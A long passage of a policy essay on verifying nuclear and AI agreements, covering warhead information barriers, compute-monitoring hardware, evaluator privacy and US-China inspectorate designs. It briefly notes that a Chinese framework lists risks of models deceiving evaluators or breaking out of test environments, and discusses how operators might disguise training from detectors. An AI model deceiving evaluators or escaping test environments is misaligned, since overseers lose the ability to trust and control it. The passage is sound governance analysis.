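A state that wants to prove it is dismantling a warhead cannot simply show the warhead to foreign inspectors. They might learn how to build one, which would breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as well as expose the state's own secrets. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010) describes a device that works around this:

1. A detector picks up gamma radiation from a sealed container.
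2. An electronic unit compares the energies of the gamma rays with those of the material that the host has declared.
3. A green light shows that the declared material is there. A red light shows that it is missing or that there is too little of it.
4. The unit deletes the measurements at once.

The first version of the device tested for radioactive cobalt as a stand-in for plutonium, and a later version tests plutonium itself. A host may regard the exact mix of plutonium isotopes in its warheads as secret, so the device checks only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports tests on plutonium samples at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014. The device could confirm in a laboratory that plutonium was weapons-grade, but its designers still called it a research tool.

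A single pass/fail light reveals very little, but if inspectors could repeat the test with any threshold they liked, ten answers would narrow the ratio to about a thousandth of its possible range. The two sides therefore have to fix the threshold in advance. The length of a measurement can also reveal information, because a stronger source needs less counting time.

### Leaking and rigging

The host fears that the inspection device will leak its secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show a passing result. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, calls the host's check for leaks "certification" and the inspector's check for rigging "authentication". Each side must finish its own check and then make sure that the other does not alter the device.

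Joint design helps because both sides know what the device should contain. The British and Norwegian teams each built a prototype from ordinary commercial components. Inspectors could ask the host to swap any module for a spare before a measurement, then take the original away and examine it.

Tolk also recommends choosing devices at random and sending them to a trusted laboratory, which may destroy them in testing. Trying a device out is not enough, because a rigged one could behave correctly until the real inspection. As an invented example, suppose the host supplies 20 devices, and the inspectors randomly pick one to use and five others to take apart. If their examination always finds tampering, the chance that a rigged device goes into use undetected is at most about 8%, however many the host has rigged.

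Random selection stops working once a device has measured a warhead, because the device may still hold secret data and the host cannot let it leave. The British and Norwegian design reduces this problem by letting inspectors examine most of the modules after use, but not the module that processed the data, which they would most want to see.

The two checks can also cause quarrels. Drawing on a Los Alamos paper, the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes a dismantlement exercise that Britain and the United States held in 2010 and 2011. The inspecting team did not expect to have to justify its authentication work. The host team wanted an equal say in it, partly because a badly handled check could make an honest host look like a cheat. The inspectors found the host's questions controlling and rebuffed them, which made the host doubt that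 the inspectors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

### What the trials found about trust

Britain and Norway swapped roles for an exercise in June 2009. Norway played Torland, a nuclear power dismantling a bomb, and Britain played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. Torland took the inspectors' phones and watches, gave them numbered notepads and read their notes before the inspectors left the secure area. It also supplied the equipment used there, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched.

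The barrier showed green all four times. The inspectors had high confidence that the same object went through the whole process, and the host was satisfied that its secrets were safe. But the inspectors could not prove that the object had been a real bomb to begin with. The exercise also skipped the hardest part of the trust problem, since the inspectors only pretended to authenticate the host's equipment.

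The inspectors used seals and cameras, the simplest substitutes for being on site, to monitor the facility while they were away. They marked each seal with a random pattern of glitter so that the host could not replace it unnoticed. However, some seals peeled off painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. The host would accept cameras only where they could see nothing sensitive, such as ceilings and unused doors. Inspectors also had to apply and photograph the seals in person, so remote monitoring could supplement visits but not replace them.

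The next exercise, in December 2010, went less smoothly. Britain played the host at its Atomic Weapons Establishment and told its team to put security first and help only when asked. The Norwegian inspectors left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantlement process. They had seen no building plans and knew too little about the containers to judge whether the host could fool the radiation detector, so the device, though good, was of limited use to them.

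The exercises raised the question of how much confidence inspectors need when they cannot see everything. King's College London studied this with the initiative in simulations that began in 2013. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) lists the participants as students from Britain, the United States, Russia, Germany, South Africa and Egypt. In the scenario, inspectors at a dismantlement site faced a gap in the record of who had controlled an item. They had to discuss the cause with their hosts and negotiate whether they could accept the gap.

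The researchers defined confidence as a judgement based on evidence, and trust as a belief about the other side's motives. *Brunts on Bowen and ElBahtimy and Hobbs and Moran* (2020) reviews their book on the simulations, which concludes that trust plays a "subtle but powerful role" where evidence runs out. That role can be harmful. In the 2009 exercise, the two teams became friendlier over the week, and the UK-Norway Initiative later warned that people may mistake their trust in each other for confidence in the process.

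These findings probably understate the difficulty between rivals. Britain and Norway are allies, and the students had no real secrets to protect. The King's College researchers themselves wanted more work on hostile relationships and deception. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, notes that no treaty has yet included warhead verification.

### Checking a training run

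An AI developer can hide its code, data and model from inspectors in a similar way. Under compute accounting, described earlier, inspectors already ask a yes-or-no question: could the chips have carried out a forbidden training run in the time nobody has explained? Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose equipment that could help answer it without showing inspectors the developer's work.

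Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 2 million chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips reports that in 30 days it spent 1.5 million chip-hours on one training run and the other 5.7 million on answering customers. The check could go as follows:

1. Devices on the cables in and out of the data centre compute a hash of all the data that passes. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes, but nobody can work back from it to the data. The developer also submits hashes of its code and of regular snapshots of the model in training.
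2. The developer keeps all the data. The inspectors hold only the hashes and the times at which they arrived.
3. The inspectors pick entries from the developer's work register at random. The developer sends the matching data to a secure computing cluster, which confirms that the data fits the hashes and then repeats the work.
4. The cluster tells the inspectors only whether each entry checked out. They can then report that the run stayed within the limit or that they could not confirm it.

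To break the limit, the developer would have had to pass off at least 500,000 chip-hours of training as customer work, or about 9% of the work in that category. If a fraction p of the entries is false and the inspectors check k of them, the chance that they pick at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 8.8% of entries are misreported (p = 0.088) and inspectors check 50 of them (k = 50), the chance of finding at least one misreported entry is about 99%. If each entry covers 100 chip-hours, the cluster has to repeat only 5,000 chip-hours of work, less than 0.1% of the month's total. Smaller violations take more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that inspectors need 3,200 checks for a 96% chance of detecting misreporting that affects one record in a thousand.

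The developer can check for leaks with an optical splitter, a passive part that copies the light going to the inspectors. The developer can then confirm that the inspectors receive the correct hashes and nothing more. This is close to what Daley means by filterability. The design also does not need a processor that both sides trust, because no known test can fully rule out that a capable state has tampered with a chip.

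The system works only if the two sides agree how much difference to allow between repeated AI computations, which do not always give identical results, and if somebody guards the building so that no data leaves by another route. The devices make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, but they do not directly stop the work, and they cannot find a second data centre elsewhere. Cankaya and colleagues designed the system mainly for models that answer customers, so checking training would require more than they specify. They have not built it, but expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

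### The mutually verified data centre

The secure cluster that repeats the work may be the hardest part to agree on, since it briefly holds the developer's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes that the parties build, maintain and guard such a data centre together. Both sides would receive the results without being able to read the data inside.

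The Oxford report deliberately makes four pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training across many small data centres at little cost, better algorithms rapidly increase what a given number of chips can do, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to govern even that work in detail. A plan that works under all four should also work in easier conditions.

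Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the hashes. One uses "confidential computing", a security feature of some existing AI chips that hides data even from the machine's owner. The other adds new hardware to the network, built only for verification. Hardware with such a narrow purpose does not need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival states could make it together in an older type of chip factory. By contrast, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it, the same difficulty Tolk describes for warhead detectors.

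The Oxford report judges that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, verification of AI-enabled weapons would be limited. The report also suggests that some external devices might take only several months to develop and deploy. That estimate is optimistic for a complete system, because the report leaves many questions open about the cost, difficulty and time involved in using network hardware at scale, and lists a realistic plan for the shared data centre as an unsolved problem.

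### RAND's six layers

In their RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues propose combining six methods so that the whole system does not fail if one method does. They consider only AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, and assume that the inspected state is determined to hide any violation.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip security features** | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Some versions common, but not secure enough against states |
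| **Network taps** | Jointly vetted devices compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs research, and new hardware for the strongest versions |
| **Analog sensors** | Power meters and similar sensors help estimate total computing, while secure chips repeat some of the declared work | Needs research, sensors and secure clusters |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up |
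| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents |
| **National intelligence** | States spy on each other | Already in use |

Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent and think each could eventually verify compliance by itself. They also warn that a state could probably get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers are also not fully independent, because network taps and analog sensors both need a secure cluster to analyse what they collect. One compromised cluster could therefore weaken both layers.

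*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that secure areas on AI chips still need research before governments can rely on them for enforcement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* warns that current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

### A trial with one chip

Some early tests of the analog sensors have been promising. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a model, answered requests or sat idle. Kimpson built a detector using examples of permitted work but none of training. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised it. When the detector ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training,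 with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Other researchers have instead taught detectors to recognise training itself. The detector in Kimpson, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) reached 97% accuracy and the one in Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98%, but both did worse against some disguises they had not been trained on.

Kimpson's result is good evidence that the method can work, but not yet that it would work in a data centre. The model was tiny by current standards, and the experiment did not include an operator who adapted to the detector. The detector also depends on recordings of permitted work from the operator's own chip. Gaps in those recordings will cause constant false alarms, which inspectors will notice, but if the operator has corrupted the recordings, the detector can fail to detect training without any sign that something is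 wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings closely.

The probe is also not an information barrier, because in Kimpson's setup the inspector owns it and receives the full record of the current. A developer might find that record too revealing. A version for use between rivals would need to process the record on site and send out only an alarm.

### When evaluators have secrets too

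So far the inspected party has had nearly all the secrets, but evaluators of AI models have some of their own. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this the problem of mutual privacy. In their terms, each side has a set of private information P and a set R that it requires from the other. With M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator, the problem exists when

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

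Evaluators and developers each need something the other wants to hide. An evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, details of its training, or proof of which version it is testing. The developer has commercial and security reasons to keep all of these private. The evaluator must hide its test questions so the developer cannot train the model on them. Tests of dangerous abilities may also contain information that would be harmful if it leaked.

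CAISI could keep its private tests secret because it ran the Chinese models on its own servers. An evaluator cannot run a model on its own servers if the developer keeps the model private. If it sends its questions through the developer's online service, the developer can record them. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3, which was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of a reasoning test called ARC-AGI, not the fully secret set. They argue that the evaluator's privacy is seldom considered in current arrangements for outside testing.

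A mutually verified data centre could in principle protect both sides. The developer would put in the model, the evaluator would put in the tests, and only the scores would come out. But the developer would have to accept a score from a test it had never seen, and might worry that the test was unfair or was an attempt to extract the model. Harack and colleagues suggest "meta-evaluations", which would show that a secret test does what its owner says and has no other purpose. They acknowledge that such checks may never be perfect.

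### Who builds, certifies and repairs the equipment

A barrier lets a party accept an inspector whom it does not trust at all. In the earlier inequality, b > q × f × L, the barrier makes f, the share of secrets exposed, very small while barely reducing b, the benefit. Suppose that b is 8, that the party would lose 100 if a rival learned everything, and that the barrier's answers reveal 1% of the party's secrets. Even if the inspector is certain to tell the rival, the expected loss is 1, well below the benefit of 8.

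But the party now depends on the equipment. If there is also a chance d that the device secretly leaks everything, the party accepts only when

b > q × f × L + d × L

With these invented numbers, d has to be below 7%. The party no longer has to worry much about the inspector's loyalty, but it must be reasonably confident that the hardware has no hidden fault. This can be an improvement, because engineers from both sides can take a device apart, which makes it easier to check than an inspector's motives. Engineers can still miss things, however. If Gellman's sources were right, Iraqi technicians missed the antennas hidden in UNSCOM's relay stations.

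Each technical method leaves the parties with something to trust. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares several. Secure areas on chips require trust in the chip's manufacturer. Repeating a computation with several providers works if at least one of them is honest. Spot checks take less computation but give only probabilistic assurance. Cryptographic proofs do not depend on trusted hardware, but they take a lot of computation.

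Who builds the hardware therefore matters as much as who does the inspecting. New features on AI chips might need help from manufacturers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and each would look partisan to the other's government. Joint production is fairer but slower, and both sides need engineers good enough to spot a problem. A state without them would have to rely on someone else's experts, whose loyalty it might also doubt. Cankaya and colleagues would instead let each side depend only on components it trusts, though both would still rely on the people who guard the building.

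Certification has to be repeated, because every repair gives somebody a chance to alter the device. Tolk would let only trusted people be alone with certified equipment, and both sides would presumably want to check any new part. A warhead inspection can wait for these checks, but a commercial data centre loses money if it stops. If it keeps running without the device, the inspectors have a gap in their records, much like the one the students in the King's College simulations had to argue about. Spare devices that both sides have already checked would shorten the gap, but both sides would still have to agree on what happens when the spares run out.

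## Proposals for inspecting AI in the United States and China

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly agreed to let the other, or any international body, inspect its AI developers or data centres. They had agreed only to discuss AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Some researchers have proposed bodies that could carry out inspections.

### What the two governments have agreed

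President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed official AI talks in Beijing in May 2026. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the Chinese announcement gave no details of the talks' content, while US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted them to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

On September 20 Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* reports that China did not publicly endorse the idea at first. China endorsed it publicly within a week. After Xi's visit to Washington, a White House fact sheet announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss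 AI incidents*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both. But the Greek technology outlet InfoCom (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify or what each side would disclose.

Bessent said on November 10 that the talks would cover assessing advanced models before deployment and keeping them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Three days later, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked both countries to turn their leaders' understandings into concrete policies and objected to defining security too broadly, according to Minh Phương (2026) in *Trung Quốc*. Taiwan's United Daily News gave November 27 as the date of the next round. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange experience of testing models, a much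 smaller step than letting one side test the other's models.

The incident channel relies on each government to report accidents in its own country, but a government may not hear of them. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that US federal law does not specifically require AI companies to report safety incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would need domestic reporting systems before they could agree on when to notify each other. A government may also withhold what it knows, and the channel has no inspectors who could find out. On the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer suggested, with COVID-19 in mind, that China would respond to a major incident by closing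 itself off.

Officials have said little about inspection itself. In 2026 Xi called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), but each country could run such systems alone. According to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, ruled out an agreement because "we don't have trust and we can't verify". In their Oxford report, Harack and colleagues agree that this is true now but estimate that five years of serious work could change it.

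### Espionage and containment

On September 8 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A Chinese inspector in an American laboratory might learn things that a model's answers don't reveal, such as how the company trained it.

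China also fears spying. Its authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that they say allow American surveillance (MacCarthy, 2026, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*). Its greater fear is that safety rules will keep it behind. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said those controls were not part of the AI talks. China has accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". When a reporter asked the foreign ministry on November 16 about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, the spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to closed and exclusive circles (China News Service, 2026). Schaefer thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

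Chip inspections would raise these disputes together. Suppose a Chinese data centre holds 20,000 advanced chips and obtained 3,000 of them despite American export controls. An inspector checking a limit on training needs only the total. But serial numbers would help Washington trace the sellers, and even the total would show how well the controls were working. A promise not to use the information to enforce export controls would give China little reassurance. An independent inspectorate could help by counting the chips itself and telling Washington only whether the total was within the limit.

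### China's inspection of its own developers

Chinese developers are used to inspection by their own government. In The Indian Express article *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services let regulators inspect training data and algorithms. The rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China, and some require security assessments and filings before launch.

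Chinese guidance now covers more of the dangers that worry American laboratories. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists as risks models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and it recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is not binding, and neither it nor China's rules on AI services give outside evaluators a right to work inside a laboratory, as METR does at Anthropic.

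These inspections burden companies. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that some developers held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out the first approvals. The process has since become more like registration, but developers must still run a battery of tests and submit the results. Most of this testing covers political and social content, so it's weak evidence that regulators can judge whether a model is dangerous.

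Oversight in China is also divided. Lee and Hedlin list the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries and the National Development and Reform Commission among the bodies involved, and say China has no specialised centre like the American CAISI. A Slovenian version of their article, Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, adds that many of the best experts work in private research institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models. The government has sent officials from the Cyberspace Administration and the Commission into laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models.

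China could probably order its companies to admit foreign inspectors more easily than the United States could, because Congress has not passed a law giving even American inspectors such access. China wants its relationship with the United States to be reciprocal, but the United States may not be able to offer equal access without new legislation.

Foreign inspectors could also work alongside Chinese regulators. *Local detours on a narrow path* gives the example of civil nuclear power, where international inspectors visit Chinese plants and work with two Chinese agencies under Party-led ministries. According to the paper, true independence is unrealistic for Chinese regulators, but competence and transparency are achievable. The US government would still want to know whether the regulators were enforcing the rules on Chinese companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys ways to verify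 AI agreements, does not resolve that question.

### The Safe AI Forum paper

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find common ground. It has twelve American, Chinese and European authors and was published on November 24, 2026 by the Safe AI Forum, which also runs international dialogues on AI safety. The paper argues that verification would let the two countries cooperate on more of the risks that cross borders, and that they should prepare now for AI systems that may need stricter controls. It does not propose a treaty or an inspectorate.

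Shih and colleagues draw on lessons from past cooperation. The promises that the United States and China have made to each other about AI have so far been hard to check. Bill recalls in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* that the two governments held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that in November their presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can see whether the other has kept that promise, because the evidence is inside the other's nuclear command system. Both countries do accept inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, where inspectors have a specific declaration to check.

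The paper therefore examines how to turn a broad goal into a concrete, checkable claim. On Bessent's topic of assessing models before deployment, for example, "China and the United States will test advanced models responsibly" is too vague for an inspector to check. A checkable version might read, "Before releasing this model, the developer ran the agreed cyberattack test on it, and the model scored below 40%." An inspector can check the date, the model, the test and the score separately. The governments would first have to agree on the test and the threshold, which may be as hard as agreeing on who inspects.

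Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Applied to this example, they might work as follows:

- **Oversight:** a regulator, auditor or foreign inspector watches the test, reads the records and questions staff. Chinese regulators already have some of the necessary powers. The other country has to trust these people or send its own.
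- **Proof:** the developer publishes a hash of the model before the test, then provides a cryptographic proof that the model with that hash got the reported score. The other country can check the proof itself. However, the proof says nothing about a second model that the developer never declared.
- **Infrastructure:** equipment in the data centre records what the chips are doing, which could reveal work on an undeclared model there. Both countries have to trust the equipment.

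Combining the approaches makes cheating harder. Suppose, hypothetically, that oversight would catch a false claim 50% of the time, proof 60% and infrastructure 70%. If their failures are independent, a false claim would get past all three only 6% of the time. Combining them also eases the problem of neutrality, because the two governments do not have to trust the same things. China could discount what an American inspector says and still accept the proof. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong 2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University doubts safety judgements that depend on American standards and institutions. A proof that Chinese engineers can check themselves would partly address that objection, but it would not resolve doubts about a test chosen by Americans.

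*If you can't trust then verify* argues that adversaries can agree to physical inspection but will probably never trust the same chips. If that is right, infrastructure-based verification will still need human inspectors.

The last part of the paper is about research on verification that both countries could trust. A device designed only by American engineers would look suspicious in a Chinese data centre, however well it worked. Britain and Norway dealt with the same problem by designing their warhead detector together.

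An earlier paper with two of the same authors supports joint work of this kind. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) considered whether cooperation would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner chances to do harm. They found that verification research was one of the more suitable areas. It may be safer than most partly because engineers can build a monitoring device and try to fool it using a small public model, so neither side has to reveal its best work. But the researchers would have to share the weaknesses they find, and a government that planned to cheat could learn from those weaknesses.

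The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the US government to use its official dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Neither government has announced such a project. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms they discuss vary in maturity, and that practical arrangements will need further testing and the involvement of public authorities and companies. The paper is good evidence that Chinese and Western scholars can agree on what to study, but much weaker evidence about what either government would allow.

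### Four designs for an inspectorate

The proposals for who should inspect differ in how much control they leave to the two governments. Where a proposal doesn't settle a question, the table either marks the question as open or gives the practice of the arrangement the proposal is modeled on.

| | Who appoints staff | Who may refuse entry | Who sees the data | Who judges a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
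| **Alva Myrdal Centre treaty body** | Open; in its chemical weapons model, the secretariat proposes inspectors and states can reject them | Open; automatic triggers would start the process without an accuser | The new organisation | Open |
| **Daley's secretariat** | Open; joint governance implies both states | Open; the secretariat has to request access | The secretariat, which gets only specified records | Open; the states define a significant breach beforehand |
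| **Agency on the nuclear model** | The agency's head, with its board's approval | States can reject named inspectors, but have no general right to refuse inspection | The agency, and its board where necessary | The board, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council |
| **Mutual inspection** | Each state appoints its own | The host can reject individuals, or stop all visits and face retaliation | The inspecting state, including its spies | Each state, with a joint commission for disputes |

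Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed the treaty body at the Uppsala research sprint. It would have three layers. First, a monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services, as well as information volunteered by companies. Second, inspectors would make routine visits to the largest sites, and would visit other sites when the data looked odd or a member state asked. Third, unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government had to accuse a great power.

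This would fix a weakness of the chemical weapons treaty, but the governments would then argue about what should trigger an inspection. Suppose the network checks 200 data centres every week, all of them compliant. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would cause about ten needless inspections a year, and a rate of 1% would cause about 100. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a number between three and seven inspections a year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect inspection rules to need continuous revision, because AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months. Whoever revised the trigger would have a lot of influence over who got inspected.

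Under Mark Daley's narrower proposal in War on the Rocks, the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors follow it. National law would require laboratories and cloud providers to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat governed by both states would compare those records with chip inventories and request managed access if it found a discrepancy.

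Joint governance protects each side from a secretariat loyal to the other, but it could also produce deadlock. If either government can block a request, it can stop the secretariat from acting, just as two-against-two splits stopped the neutral commission in Korea. If neither can, the outcome depends on who runs the secretariat, which is what Khrushchev argued about in 1961. Agreeing in advance on what counts as a breach would leave less room for bias. However, the definition would become outdated, because better algorithms could allow a training run below the threshold to produce a dangerous model.

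An agency on the nuclear model would have more independence in its daily work. It might also appeal to China, whose foreign ministry wants the UN at the centre of AI governance (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). But the United States and China can each veto Security Council action, so a finding against either would have little effect there. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) instead puts a coalition led by the two powers in charge of limits on AI training. Both would have a reason to support this system, but the two most important inspected parties would also be leading it.

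Mutual inspection has the best record between rivals, as the missile treaties show. But an exchange of AI inspectors would be less equal than the one at Votkinsk and Magna, because the United States is ahead in AI and inspectors could learn more from its laboratories. A bilateral agreement could also protect satellite monitoring. In the Uppsala database, all ten clauses against interfering with national monitoring and all seven bans on concealment come from bilateral treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* cites one analysis which found that a hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips could be detected, but the paper does not establish how small a site would have to be to escape notice.

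Argentina and Brazil combined mutual and international inspection, and the United States and China could try something similar. American and Chinese inspectors could visit data centres, while a small secretariat kept the records and chose the sites at random. Other countries would have to join eventually, since some host large numbers of chips.

### Inspectors from third countries

Hiring inspectors from neither power would remove the most obvious sign of partiality, but very few qualified people may be available. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5,000 people can tell from a training log whether a developer is cheating. If 90% of them are citizens of the United States, China or their close allies, 500 remain. If half of those have worked for an American or Chinese AI company or own shares in one, 250 remain. If one in ten of those would accept an inspector's salary, the inspectorate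 can hire 25 people, compared with the roughly 100 inspectors at the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons treaty.

It is hard to find an inspector that has the expertise and is not close to either government. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of almost $90 million, compared with $15 million for the American testing centre, according to Lee and Hedlin. But the institute tested Kimi K3 jointly with the US government, so China could reasonably question whether British inspectors would keep Chinese secrets from Washington.

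The Institute for Progress wants countries with national AI institutes to build their technical capacity for verification together, which could increase the number of qualified inspectors over several years. Training alone would not make inspectors independent of the United States and China, since a small country may depend on one for chips and on the other for trade. Hackers from both powers would also find the small country's inspection computers easier to break into than each other's systems.

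Third-country inspectors would be more useful in jobs that need reliability more than rare skill, such as counting chips, applying seals, guarding a shared computing cluster and choosing which records to check. American and Chinese engineers could examine the technical evidence side by side, each watching for tricks by the other. If they disagreed, a panel of three outside experts could decide, and such a panel would be easier to find than a staff of 100.

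### Whether a leading state would accept anyone

All these designs assume that both governments want an agreement. If the leading state expects lasting dominance, it may refuse even Daley's system of mutual warning, as Daley acknowledges, however neutral the inspector is.

In the earlier inequality, b > q × f × L, the argument is that b, the leader's gain from accepting inspection, may be negative. One way to write it is

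b = A − (p₀ − p₁) × D

Here A is what the leader gains from warning or restraint by its rival, and D is the value of lasting dominance. The leader's chance of lasting dominance is p₀ without the agreement and p₁ with it. Suppose A is 10 and D is 100. If the agreement cuts that chance from 30% to 15%, b is −5, and the leader refuses even inspectors who never leak. If it cuts the chance from 10% to 5%, b is 5, and the leader can accept a small risk of leaks.

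Trump often sounds like the leader in the first case. He has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins". But when Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too, according to an interview quoted in AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Inspection could help show whether China had paused. Sacks also gave the lack of verification as a reason to refuse a deal, though an official who just wanted to stay ahead might say the same.

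CAISI and DeepSeek also give conflicting estimates of the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that cannot count on keeping its lead has more to gain from watching its rival. Both countries would suffer if either lost control of an AI system.

China might refuse as well. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that it will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend extending the American lead to gain time and bargaining power, and developing verification technology. More pressure could make it harder for China to refuse, but it would also strengthen the suspicion that safety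 talks are a form of containment. A longer lead might also make the United States less interested in a deal.

The terms of an agreement affect this problem more than the choice of inspector. A cap on training would stop the leader at the limit and let the follower catch up. Daley's system of declarations would let both continue, so the leader would have to disclose its largest runs but could still carry them out. McGuire thinks even the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) favours "AI safety in parallel", a more modest alternative to inspection. Both countries would avoid arguing over inspectors, but each would have to take the other's safety work largely on trust.
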